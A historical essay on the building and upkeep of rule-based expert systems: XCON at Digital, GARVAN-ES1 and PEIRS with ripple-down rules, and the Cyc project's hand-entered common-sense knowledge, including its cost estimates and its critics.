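Digital let customers choose from a long list of options, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Before technicians could assemble one, somebody had to check the order for missing parts and decide where every board, cable and cabinet went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University (not Drew McDermott, the critic of wishful mnemonics) began working on the problem using production rules. He called his program R1, after an old joke about someone who once couldn't say "knowledge engineer" and now "are one", but Digital called it XCON.

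The program at first handled only one computer, the VAX-11/780. McDermott (1980) reports in *R1* that this computer had about 420 supported components, and that a configurer needed to know about eight properties of each, such as its voltage. That is over 3,300 facts, not counting the rules for how the parts fit together.

Those rules were fiddly. Circuit boards plug into backplanes, which are strips of connectors, and backplanes go into boxes. A box holds five small backplanes, and a large one can usually take the place of two small ones. But a large one can't go in the second and third positions, because those positions have different power regulators and all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same one. If the boards don't fit, the configurer has to add another box to the order, and possibly a cabinet to hold it.

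Experts talked about such decisions in the form "do y, unless z". This translates easily into a general rule with special cases. Three of McDermott's rules for installing power supplies, in simplified form, run:

```
A   IF    a unit in the cabinet needs a power supply, and
          there is space for one, and
          a power supply is available,
    THEN  put the power supply in the space.
```

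One XCON rule applies when the unit is a unibus adaptor, there is space for a power supply, and both a power supply and a regulator are available. XCON then puts the power supply and the regulator in that space.

C   IF    the unit is a unibus adaptor, and
          there is space for a power supply, and
          a power supply is available, and
          no regulator is available,
    THEN  add a regulator to the order.
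```

A unibus adaptor connects the computer to the channel that serves many of its peripheral devices. Suppose an order includes an adaptor and a power supply but no regulator. Rule C is a special case of rule A, so it applies first and adds a regulator to the order. The conditions of A and B then both hold. McDermott wrote the rules in OPS4, which favors a rule that uses all the data another rule uses and more, on the assumption that it fits the situation more closely. OPS4 therefore applies B, which installs the regulator.

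Configuration also needed very little trial and error. McDermott arranged the decisions so that each one affected only parts of the layout that were still undecided, and the program therefore rarely had to undo anything. The main exception was fitting boards into boxes in the best sequence. On 20 sample orders, the program applied an average of 1,056 rules to configure 88 components, and only two orders needed more than one attempt at placing the boards.

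### Knowledge that emerged from mistakes

McDermott spent a few days being tutored at Digital, read two manuals, and within three person-months had about 250 rules that could configure simple orders. He guessed that the program had half the knowledge it needed. By the end of September 1979, five months later, it had 750 rules.

The experts could easily describe the subtasks and their order, but they were poor at listing exceptions. When McDermott pressed them for anything they had left out, they typically assured him that nothing was missing. Then they saw the program's output and asked how it could possibly have done that. The missing conditions usually seemed obvious once somebody had stated them. For two subtasks, McDermott believed the experts and wrote the knowledge into ordinary Lisp code. They were wrong, and the group later replaced the code with about 25 rules.

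McDermott usually fixed a mistake by splitting a rule. He found the rule responsible, asked the expert what should have happened and how anyone could tell, and made a copy of the rule with an extra condition. Davis had used the same approach in TEIRESIAS.

In October and November 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 recent orders. McDermott reports in *The Formative Years* that they found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them in details finer than human configurers normally worked out. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980.

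Its record in the factories was worse. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: a wrong component description, a wrong rule, a missing rule, a mistake in the data typed in, and a misunderstanding by the person reporting. So the rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders and the component data in another 8%. Digital had expected the program to get at least 90% of orders right.

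McDermott's explanation was that 50 test orders had covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. This is plausible, because a situation that arises in one order in a hundred has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 orders. Most of the rules also dealt with unusual situations. On the 20 sample orders, about a third of the rules applied every time and another third never applied.

### From 250 rules to 6,200

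McDermott gave the rule counts up to 1980. Those for 1982 and 1983 come from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

| Date | Approximate number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration |
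| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for Digital's tests |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1982 | 2,000 | Covering more models |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | Covering every model sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

Of the 350 rules added in the second half of 1980, only about 100 supplied knowledge that the problem reports had shown to be missing. The other 250 gave the program new abilities. One plant manager complained that the program was less helpful than it might be because it added missing parts to incomplete orders. This surprised McDermott, since adding them was one of the main reasons for building the program. But the plant assembled what it could of an incomplete order while somebody asked the customer about the rest, and a diagram that included unordered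 parts didn't help with that. About 50 of the new rules produced a second diagram showing only the parts ordered. About 100 more handled the arrangements wanted by customers who bought many nearly identical computers, and another 100 planned room layouts.

After that, much of XCON's growth came from the expanding range of products. The number of component descriptions rose from 420 in 1979 to about 5,500 in late 1983, according to KubeDojo. Most of these facts were not hard to elicit, but somebody had to collect them from scattered records, often on paper.

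If half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, Digital's engineers were changing about 12 rules every working day by 1987. INTERNIST-1's findings changed far more slowly.

### What the upkeep cost

By December 1980 Digital had a group of 12 looking after the program. Besides the manager, three people collected component data, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on how the program fitted into the company's procedures. A year of the group's work was more than twelve times the labour that went into the first usable version. Some of that work extended the program to another model of computer, which is hard to separate from upkeep when the subject the program covers keeps growing.

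The engineers took about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the improved language to which McDermott's group had moved the rules. Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that the company needed about a year to take over maintenance, even with a great deal of help from Carnegie-Mellon. Polit considered maintenance "perhaps the most important" step in building an expert system and probably the most expensive. Digital then set up a formal programme to train knowledge engineers, whom Feigenbaum had complained were in short supply, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

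Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching document, reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was estimated to save Digital $25 million a year. The document does not break down the savings or indicate whether they are net of staff costs. Still, a group several times the size of the original 12 would probably have cost well under $25 million a year.

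The setting also helped XCON, as it had PUFF. Every order needed a configuration anyway, and technicians worked directly from XCON's diagrams. Up to nine months could pass between an order and assembly, so checking the order when it arrived left time to fix any errors.

XCON was too slow for a while. The average order took about 2.5 minutes of computing time in late 1979 and about 15 minutes in August 1980, after orders had become more complex and Digital had moved the program to a slower machine. The company wanted less than two minutes. A new version of the OPS5 interpreter, written in a faster language, was expected to cut the time to about 1.5 minutes without any change to the rules.

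### Why each new rule became harder to add

In 1980 McDermott wrote that refining and extending a rule-based system was "quite easy". Seven years later Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. This difficulty came partly from the features that had made the early additions easy.

One of these is how OPS chooses between rules. On its own, rule A is wrong, because it would install a unibus adaptor's power supply without the regulator. It does no harm only because rule B takes precedence. Suppose Digital introduces a cabinet in which power supplies go in a different place, and an engineer adds rule D to put them there. An order with an adaptor in the new cabinet satisfies both B and D. Neither uses all of the other's data, so neither counts as the special case, and OPS has to choose on other grounds. If it applies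 B, the power supply goes in the wrong place, and if it applies D, the regulator is left out. Each rule looks correct, and the engineer who wrote D may never have read B. Somebody can remember such connections among a few hundred rules, but not among 6,200 that change constantly.

Many rules also did more than one job. In 1980 only 480 of the program's 772 rules held knowledge about configuration, and McDermott noted that many of those had dual functions. The rest counted things, printed results or moved the program from one subtask to the next. One of the 480 concerns multiplexers, boards that connect terminals to the computer and need space on an outside panel. If the next board is a multiplexer, there are enough free slots, and the program already has the electrical load on the channel and the position of the backplane, the rule switches the program to the subtask of checking for panel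 space. The rule combines a fact about multiplexers with control over the order of work, including conditions that make sure other rules have already run. Clancey found the same mixture in MYCIN's rules.

McDermott's group had already run into a mild version of the problem. By early 1980 the 750 rules had accumulated redundancies, clumsy methods, and many specific rules where one general rule would have done. Four people rewrote the program in about four person-months, longer than McDermott had expected. They removed about 100 unnecessary rules and 50 that the new language made redundant. Simplifying the rest saved another 150, and they added about 50 new ones, which left 500. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece was unavoidable in such a field but would probably leave a "convoluted" knowledge base, and he predicted that one rewrite would not be enough.

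Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and started rewriting XCON in it. RIME made the order of work explicit by having engineers declare which step of a decision each rule belonged to, such as proposing a choice, rejecting one, or carrying out the one that remained. A rule about regulators would then not have to compete with a general rule about power supplies, because each would belong to a known step. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier XCON-in-RIME might be to maintain, but Digital was still writing it at the time, so their study is better evidence that XCON was hard to maintain than that RIME solved the problem.

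### A thyroid laboratory that never finished

XCON's upkeep could be attributed to Digital's changing product line, but GARVAN-ES1 became difficult to maintain even though its task was narrow and its subject stable. From 1984 it interpreted about 6,000 blood tests of thyroid function a year at a Sydney hospital. Its knowledge base grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. The system's interpretations had been mostly acceptable from the start, and the later growth raised its accuracy by only a few percentage points. Paul Compton, who worked on the system, found that there was always one more important change to make.

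An invented example shows how even a simple rule can swell. When the thyroid produces too little hormone, the pituitary gland releases more TSH, the hormone that stimulates it. So the first version of a rule might be:

```
IF    TSH is high
THEN  the thyroid is underactive.
```

Then the laboratory receives a test from a patient who already takes thyroxine tablets for an underactive thyroid. The useful comment here is that the dose may be too low. The engineer adds a rule for patients on tablets, and has to amend the old one so that both don't apply:

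```
IF    TSH is high, and
      the patient does not take thyroxine
THEN  the thyroid is underactive.

IF    TSH is high, and
      the patient takes thyroxine
THEN  the dose may be too low.
```

Another patient started taking the tablets only two weeks ago. TSH takes several weeks to settle, so it is too early to judge the dose. Covering this case requires a third rule and another condition on the second. After each change, the engineer has to rerun old cases, as MYCIN's builders did. The pathologist supplied the new knowledge in a sentence, but most of the work goes into reconciling it with the old.

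### Reasons that depend on the alternative

In 1990 Compton and Jansen explained the difficulty differently from Feigenbaum, who thought experts knew more than they could say. In their view, experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context. Suppose a pathologist diagnoses an underactive thyroid. If a colleague thinks the patient is healthy, the pathologist will point to the high TSH. If a colleague suspects that the patient's tablets are too weak, the pathologist will say that the patient isn't taking any. Both answers are correct and complete for the argument at hand. The problem arises when an engineer writes one of them down as a rule that is supposed to hold in every context.

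This would explain why XCON's experts sincerely said they had nothing to add and then found the missing conditions obvious. Until they saw a bad layout, those conditions had nothing to rule out. But Compton and Jansen drew the explanation from one system, and it doesn't exclude Feigenbaum's. The business students who graded lecturers produced poor rules even though they had just judged the cases.

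If the context is what goes missing, a knowledge base should store it. That is the idea behind ripple-down rules. An expert never edits an old rule. Each correction becomes an exception, attached to the rule that gave the wrong conclusion and stored with the case that prompted it. The thyroid example looks like this, with three invented patients:

```
Rule 1  IF TSH is high
        THEN the thyroid is underactive
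        Stored case: Anna, high TSH, no tablets

   EXCEPT
   Rule 2  IF the patient takes thyroxine
           THEN the dose may be too low
           Stored case: Ben, high TSH, tablets for three years

      EXCEPT
      Rule 3  IF the tablets started under six weeks ago
              THEN it is too early to judge the dose
              Stored case: Cara, high TSH, tablets for two weeks
```

1. Anna's test arrives, and the pathologist enters Rule 1 to deal with it.
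2. Ben's test satisfies Rule 1, so the program reports an underactive thyroid. The pathologist rejects this and gives the right comment.
3. The program compares Ben with Anna, whose case it stored with Rule 1, and lists the differences. Ben is older, say, and takes tablets. The pathologist picks the tablets.
4. That difference becomes the condition of Rule 2. Since Anna takes no tablets, the new rule can't change her result.
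5. Cara's test passes through Rules 1 and 2 and gets Ben's comment. The pathologist rejects it, compares Cara with Ben, and picks the date on which the tablets started. This becomes Rule 3.

To interpret a new test, the program starts at Rule 1 and moves to an exception only when the rule above it holds. The last rule satisfied gives the conclusion. A patient with normal TSH who started tablets last week meets the condition of Rule 3 but not Rule 1, so the program never checks Rule 3 and goes on to any rules it has for other results. Rule 3 is not accurate for thyroid patients in general, but it only has to be right for patients who satisfy Rules 1 and 2.

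Compton and colleagues rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this form, replacing about 650 rules with 550 simpler ones. People could now add ten rules an hour, up from about two a day. Some of that speed must come from doing the job a second time, when the diagnoses were settled and the hard cases known. McDermott's group had also cut its rules by a third when it started again, using an ordinary rule language.

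### A pathologist without an engineer

PEIRS, which added comments to laboratory reports at a Sydney hospital, was a better test because it did not start as a copy of an older rule base. Glenn Edwards, a pathologist, added and corrected its rules while using it, without a knowledge engineer. PEIRS probably got further than TEIRESIAS because the expert had only to say what the right comment was and which feature of the case justified it. Edwards did not have to know how a new rule would interact with 500 others. But he worked with the method's inventors, so PEIRS doesn't show how a pathologist with no interest in expert systems would have managed.

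In a tutorial, Preston, Compton, Edwards and colleagues describe the method as one in which experts build and maintain their own knowledge bases. The original version could give only one conclusion per case, which is awkward for a patient with two unrelated problems. A later version allows several.

Ripple-down rules have drawbacks too. An exception applies only where somebody attached it, so the pathologist may have to enter the same knowledge several times. If the knowledge base also has a branch for low TSH, where the comment for patients on tablets is that the dose may be too high, Rule 3 does not apply there. The pathologist has to enter the six-week exception again when a case shows that it is missing. The comparison with a stored case also protects only that case. A badly chosen exception might apply to another patient whom Rule 1 had handled correctly, and nobody would know until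 a similar test came in.

The method also leaves gaps in the knowledge base until a case exposes them. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, a later paper from Compton's group, defends this on the ground that most combinations of data a program could meet never occur in practice. Checking whether a knowledge base covers them all is therefore not much use, and an expert cannot be asked about every one. But according to the same paper, systems that look fairly complete still make stupid errors.

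Waiting for errors works in a laboratory where a pathologist already reads and signs the reports, because a wrong comment takes only a moment to correct. It would be reckless in a system that acted without review. The method would also have been hard to transfer to XCON, where a single order went through about a thousand steps and a mistake at one might not show until much later. Above all, it needs a steady supply of real cases and an expert with a reason to look at each one. Pathology laboratories have both, but there is no daily supply of cases about everyday events such as people sitting down, pouring coffee or losing their keys.

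## Cyc and the entry of common sense by hand

Without a supply of cases, anyone who wants a program to reason about everyday events has to write the knowledge down from scratch. Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, began doing this in 1984 with Cyc (short for "encyclopedia"), a project to record the general knowledge that nearly all adults share. Lenat expected it to cure both the brittleness of expert systems and the slowness of building them.

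In *Cyc*, a long and critical history from 2025, Liu traces the idea to two discovery programs that Lenat had written. AM, finished in 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for developing new ones. It reached the prime numbers, then ran out of interesting things to do and turned to trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could invent new rules of thumb, but it also ran out of interesting things to do. Lenat concluded that a program can keep learning only if it already has a great deal of knowledge to compare new things with.

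One professor and a few students could not write that much. According to Stanford Magazine, American technology companies had founded a research consortium, MCC, in 1982 because they feared Japan would take over the computer market, and MCC had money for long projects. Lenat moved to its laboratory in Austin, Texas.

### How a bigger knowledge base would grow faster

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) set out the argument a year into the project. When specialists run out of specialist knowledge, they fall back on more general knowledge. Encyclopedias contain some of it, and the rest is common sense that they take for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Specialists also borrow ideas from unrelated subjects. A doctor with no treatment left to try might think of the disease as an enemy and ask what a general would do.

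Expert systems have no common sense to fall back on when their rules fail. Lenat and colleagues described a medical rule that concludes a patient has a symptom if the doctor asks about it and the patient says yes. The rule fails when patients lie. A builder would normally patch it with a list of things people lie about, and would have to revise the list as social attitudes changed. Human readers can easily miss this gap because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has only the labels, as Drew McDermott had complained when he proposed renaming UNDERSTAND to G0034.

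With Cyc, the expert would first have to explain each term by linking it to frames already in the knowledge base. An interview question is a kind of querying, which is a kind of communicating and also involves remembering. The general frames list what these activities require, such as a listener who understands the message and a speaker who wants to send it. The program collects these requirements and negates each one to find ways the rule might fail, which produces six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to give it. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered it or not wanted to ask. Because patients receive a service from doctors, the program can infer that the last of these is unlikely.

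Nobody has to write these exceptions for this rule, and the same frames could supply them for a police interview. But Lenat and colleagues picked the frames that suited their example. They acknowledged that a fuller knowledge base would generate more and more exceptions, most of them increasingly unlikely, so the program would also need to decide when to stop.

The same large store would help with acquisition. Minsky had observed that people usually learn something new by finding something similar that they already know and noting the differences. Builders of expert systems did this by hand when they copied an existing rule and changed it, a method that Lenat and colleagues called copy and edit. A system with a couple of hundred rules often has nothing close enough to copy, but a very large one nearly always would, so every entry would make later ones easier. Copying would also keep entries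 consistent, because people who start from an existing structure tend to preserve its meaning.

Lenat wanted the program to do some of the copying itself. For example, it might hold an analogy between medicine and warfare that matches bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons. If it had a military rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could propose one and make most of the substitutions. Lenat and colleagues called even manual copy and edit highly cost-effective but gave no timings. They also conceded that their ideas about analogy might not scale up.

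### An article about coke

The Cyc project planned to encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, one of each type, and then hire a large staff to copy and edit these into the other 30,000. Two articles belonged to the same type if someone could easily turn one into the other, so lions and tigers shared a type but cheese and cheesemaking did not.

The first article was three sentences about coke. It describes a hard, grey, porous fuel with a lot of carbon in it, which remains after someone heats bituminous coal without air, and which blast furnaces use to get metal out of ore. The builders began with the facts the article states. In simplified form, two of the resulting frames were:

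```
COKE
    a kind of:         SOLID FUEL SUBSTANCE
    colour:            grey
    ingredients:       carbon, in high abundance
    hardness:          high
    porosity:          high
    used as input to:  SMELTING
    left over from:    COKING

COKING
    a kind of:         INDUSTRIAL CHEMICAL PROCESS
    inputs:            bituminous coal
    operation:         heating
    residue:           coke
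    constraints:       no air present,
                       temperature above 550
```

These frames required dozens more, one for every concept they mention and one for every kind of slot, since Cyc describes slots in frames too. The entry for hardness also proved wrong when the builders tried to answer questions with it. Coke is hard compared with coal but not compared with diamond, so they changed the slot to give coke's hardness relative to other solid fuels.

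Next they moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it held. They looked for repetition, unusually elaborate entries, and facts that took far more symbols in Cyc's notation than in English. The frames for coking and smelting, for example, both contained the statement that the process applies its operation to its inputs under its constraints. This is true of any process, so they moved it to the general frame for processes. The entry that gained the most was about irrigation. They moved nearly all of its script up to a frame about transporting things, and could then add evaporation, drifting clouds and rain quickly, because each also moves water from one place to another.

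The third step was to write down what the article leaves out because readers already know it. Half a piece of coke, for example, is still coke. Hard things are usually not porous, which is why the combination is worth mentioning. A fuel stores energy that people can release at another time or place. A process starts and stops, and may leave something behind where its inputs were. People run an industrial process because they value its outputs more than its inputs. Lenat and colleagues were surprised at how often an article like this depended on economics and human motives.

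Cyc's builders also looked for knowledge that connects one sentence to the next. The coke article needed none, since its sentences could come in any order, but stories about people needed a lot. John McCarthy had supplied two sentences in which Napoleon dies on St Helena and Wellington is saddened. The reader has to infer that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. If Napoleon's barber had died there instead, nobody would expect Wellington to know. To explain the difference, the builders had to work out why people pass on news about the famous, and they ended up entering a tree of human goals.

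Finally, they collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer, and added whatever knowledge was missing when the program failed. Three sentences about coke, the fuel, had required them to add knowledge of physics, economics and psychology. This made the method laborious, but it also supported Lenat's argument for the method, since almost none of the added knowledge was specific to coke.

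### Six ways to have small wings

Writing an entry could be quick once somebody had decided what it should say. Deciding was harder. One of the statements the builders wanted to enter was that grebes, a family of diving birds, have small wings. Lenat and colleagues found six things this might mean:

1. The wings are short as measured with a ruler.
2. The wings are short going by what one would expect of an aquatic bird.
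3. The wings are short going by what one would expect from the size of a grebe's other parts.
4. The wings are shorter than those of most aquatic birds.
5. The wings are short compared with the rest of the grebe's body.
6. The wings are smaller in proportion to the body than those of most aquatic birds.

The writer meant the sixth. Suppose a large grebe has 30-centimetre wings and a 75-centimetre body, while a typical aquatic bird has 24-centimetre wings and a 40-centimetre body. The grebe's wings are longer than the typical bird's, so the fourth meaning is false. But they are only 0.4 times the length of its body, compared with 0.6 for the typical bird, so the sixth is true. If somebody enters the fourth meaning instead, the program will wrongly conclude that the grebe has shorter wings, and the mistake will not be obvious from the entry.

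The builders gave each meaning its own kind of slot, with a formula that defined it. After that, an enterer who knew which meaning was right could record the fact in seconds. Lenat and colleagues hoped that good editing tools would leave the enterer with only the decision about what to say. But making that decision still takes time, which limits how much better tools can save. Copying a frame does not remove the decision either, since someone who turns the grebe frame into a penguin frame still has to check that a penguin's wings are small in the same sense.

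### The 1985 estimate

Lenat and colleagues made forecasts specific enough to be tested. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a single paragraph. The researchers estimated that one person could encode a paragraph a day, which they considered conservative. At 200 working days a year, the job would take about 150 person-years. Thirty people could do it in five years, which fits the plan to employ between 10 and 50 people to enter knowledge from 1988 to 1993. The estimate left out the first 400 articles and the first half of the common sense, which the researchers expected to encode themselves much more slowly.

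A second, more important forecast was of how many new common-sense frames each article would need. In autumn 1985 each new article needed dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that this would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles, so the last 25,000 would need 2,500 new frames. If each article went on needing two dozen, those 25,000 would need 600,000, and an estimate of a paragraph a day would be hopeless. The researchers wrote that if the need for new frames did not taper off, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and they would have to give the people entering knowledge new tools and check the consistency of their work more closely.

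The estimate of the work soon grew. In 1986 Lenat put it at no fewer than 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and thought it would probably take twice that. Because the project changed its target, it seems never to have published the number of new frames per article, which is needed to test the second forecast.

### From the ink to the white space

By 1990, when Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha published a midterm report, the project had shifted from encoding what encyclopedias say to encoding what they leave out. Liu describes this as a move from the black ink to the white space around it. Botanists on the staff had to enter what other people think about plants, including beliefs a botanist would correct, such as that a banana isn't a berry.

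The new target, common sense, was closer to Lenat's purpose than encyclopedia articles were, but progress toward it was harder to measure. People entering an encyclopedia know how many articles remain, whereas common sense has no fixed list of items to enter. The change also made the copy-and-edit method less central, since the original plan relied on a supply of similar articles.

The midterm report nevertheless said that the project was on schedule. The project also had to settle on an enormous set of concepts. Lenat later admitted that he had wasted time on the most general categories until a visit to Tokyo in 1986 changed his mind. A Japanese project with similar aims had divided everything into things with souls, including large trees, and things without, including small trees. Its builders therefore had to enter twice the fact that trees need water, but their system worked. Lenat decided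 that an awkward ontology only made a knowledge base longer.

The notation was a more serious obstacle. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, listed statements that the original frames handled badly:

- A relation among three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio.
- A belief about somebody else's wishes.
- A general statement such as "every married person married someone".
- A statement about other entries, such as who wrote them and when.
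- A statement limited to particular circumstances, such as that drivers needn't make eye contact while they talk.

Over several years the team moved to a form of logic that could express all of these, and so largely accepted McCarthy's argument that a general store of common sense needs a more expressive language than expert systems had used. By then the team had been entering knowledge for years. According to Liu, a large rewrite around 1990 undid some of the progress, and the team had to put its knowledge into the new language by hand.

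The team also stopped attaching a certainty number to each assertion, a practice it had shared with MYCIN's builders. Dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and they were tempted to adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would narrowly outrank another. Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default. When they conflict, it compares the arguments for and against, sometimes using an entry that marks one assertion as less likely than another.

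Cyc assigns each assertion to one or more contexts, because assertions that are true in different situations would otherwise contradict each other. For example, people can usually see one another's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness they can see neither.

The more expressive notation made inference harder, a trade-off Levesque and Brachman had predicted. Stephen Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), thought that Lenat at first saw finding correct inferences as the main problem. Lenat's team gave up the guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its entries, and wrote specialized inference engines for common kinds of problem. There were two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually over 1,100. The team switched off the most general engine in 2010 because Cyc ran faster without it.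 The expressive notation therefore required a large amount of programming, on top of the work of entering knowledge.

### When would Cyc start to read?

Lenat never expected people to enter all of Cyc's knowledge. He compared the handwritten part to the water poured into a pump to start it. He expected that Cyc would eventually understand enough to read ordinary text and acquire knowledge by itself. The table gives the date expected for this at various stages. Most of the figures after 1985 come from Liu's essay, and the 1995 row is from Lenat.

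| Date | Assertions in Cyc | What the builders expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Not counted this way | A desk encyclopedia encoded by about 1993 |
| About 1990 | 1 million | Enough knowledge to learn by reading in 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million entered by hand, after the change of notation | Language understanding and machine learning within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 10 million during 2002, and 100 million by 2007 |
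| 2015 | 15 million | Hand-priming 95% complete |
| About 2022 | 30 million | Reading still not achieved |

Estimates of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. Around 1990 its builders thought a million assertions amounted to 0.1% of common sense, and that Cyc would need 10% to 50% before it could learn by itself. That works out to 100 million to 500 million assertions. A 1991 magazine article put the break-even point at about 10 million. In 1995 Lenat put the critical mass at a million, which Cyc had by then. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million, Lenat considered the job nearly finished.

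The team had estimated the size of common sense in several ways, all of which gave about a million concepts. One calculation multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Minsky's assumed 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 and four new concepts an hour, which gives 800,000. His figure for waking hours was too high, since someone awake for 16 hours a day has only about 123,000 by that age.

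In 2016 Lenat announced that Cyc was essentially done. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a new company, Lucid, that would sell Cyc, and plans for a personal assistant with its general knowledge. A Wired profile, *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), reported that Cyc had 15 million rules and named Goldman Sachs as a user. Lenat said that most of the knowledge still to be added was specialized, in fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

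Cyc's promise in 1985 was that common sense would make specialist knowledge quick to acquire, but 31 years later people still had to add the specialist knowledge.

### Eighty minutes or eight

According to Liu, Cyc has about 30 million assertions and took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. In a 2022 memoir, *Creating a 30-Million-Rule System*, Lenat estimated that a rule took about 80 minutes to produce, including elicitation beforehand and testing and debugging afterwards.

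These figures cannot all describe the same thing. At 80 minutes each, 30 million entries would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 person-years of 2,000 hours, which is ten times the effort the project used. Even if all 2,000 person-years had gone into writing rules, the average would be 8 minutes per assertion.

Earlier figures have the same problem. Lenat reported in 1995 that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten assertions, or about one every 12 minutes. For a later project on terrorism, Cycorp, the company that had taken over Cyc from MCC, said that an intelligence specialist with light training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds. An assertion that a named person joined a named group in a certain year goes into a prepared form, but one about how people react to deaths has to fit with everything else Cyc contains about people.

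The most likely explanation is that the 80-minute figure applies to general rules like the second kind, while most of the 30 million are simpler. Some may not have been written by hand. Lenat distinguished the million axioms that people had entered by 1995 from millions more that Cyc had inferred and stored, but later totals may sometimes have combined the two.

Lenat called the exact number of assertions in Cyc a "red herring" and gave the example of its entries for about a thousand occupations. Cyc had one general rule, that two occupations are largely separate unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand statements such as "surgeons are doctors". Without the general rule, somebody would have had to enter up to a million statements, such as that surgeons are rarely masons and doctors are rarely plumbers. One knowledge base can therefore be a thousand times larger than another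 and contain no more knowledge, so Cyc's growth to 30 million assertions does not measure how much common sense it held.

The figures don't show whether entry became faster. By Lenat's 1995 numbers, each person-year produced 10,000 assertions. The next 29 million took 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 each, a 50 percent improvement over 27 years. The dollar figures suggest a larger improvement. Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002, when it held roughly 1.5 million assertions, or $40 apiece. The rest cost about $5 apiece. Liu suspects that the later savings came from commercial projects, in which staff only had to formalize business rules that were already on paper. Ordinary practice could also account for them. Neither calculation suggests that Cyc had begun to acquire knowledge by itself, which should have produced growth far beyond what the staff could enter.

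### The critics and Lenat's replies

Some critics thought the plan would fail no matter how fast people worked. Drew McDermott had once supported Hayes's programme of writing down everyday knowledge in logic, but his 1987 paper *A Critique of Pure Reason* argued that the programme had made little progress because it assumed that most reasoning is deduction, or close to it. When a car won't start, the cause could be a flat battery or an empty tank, so a person can't deduce which it is and has to guess and then check. On this view, a collection of true statements does little to specify how a program should reason, and builders who put off writing the program will not find out which statements they need.

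Cyc still used frames in 1987, and McDermott's main targets were the logicians, so the criticism applies better to the Cyc of the 1990s. Lenat replied that Cyc weighed arguments rather than relying on deduction alone, and that its methods of reasoning were part of the knowledge base. This answers part of the objection, but the team then had to supply methods for guessing and checking as well as facts about cars. The hundreds of specialized engines suggest how much work that took.

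The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith attacked the foundations of Cyc in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He was responding to a paper in which Lenat and Feigenbaum extended Feigenbaum's case for knowledge, arguing that intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge but no undiscovered method of reasoning. Smith objected that they had jumped from broad intuitions to a huge engineering project without a theory of what it is for a program to represent something. He also held that a statement's meaning depends on the situation and on how someone uses it, so nobody can write that meaning down once for every purpose.

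Lenat and Feigenbaum replied to Smith in the same journal, arguing that researchers learn most by building a system and seeing where it surprises them. Lenat said that philosophers who wanted to settle the categories first had "Hamlet syndrome". Building Cyc did surprise the team, partly in the way Smith's argument would suggest, and the team responded by adding contexts. These made Cyc's entries more accurate but added to the work. In 2010 Jordi Conesa and colleagues, who had studied a version of Cyc released to researchers, reported that even a trained person could easily take several minutes to choose the right context for an entry. That choice alone could use up most of the 8-minute average.

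Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, attended a demonstration of Cyc in April 1994 and published an account of it. Cyc could find photographs by reasoning about captions written in its own notation, such as one about a girl on a white lounge chair. Pratt had brought a list of everyday questions, and he found large gaps when he went beyond the prepared examples. He made only one visit, while Cyc's notation was changing, but his account was a rare look at the system by an outsider.

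The following year Lenat addressed whether a simpler system without common sense would do as well. He wrote that nobody knew and that experience would settle it, which was a fair answer in 1995. Twenty years later Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to the symbolic approach, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. They could not tell how much of it dealt with common sense and how much with special applications. In 2016 Davis added that a person asked to name anything interesting done with Cyc would be largely at a loss. Public trials run for the US defence research agency DARPA and for Project Halo tested how well Cyc handled specialist material, not common sense.

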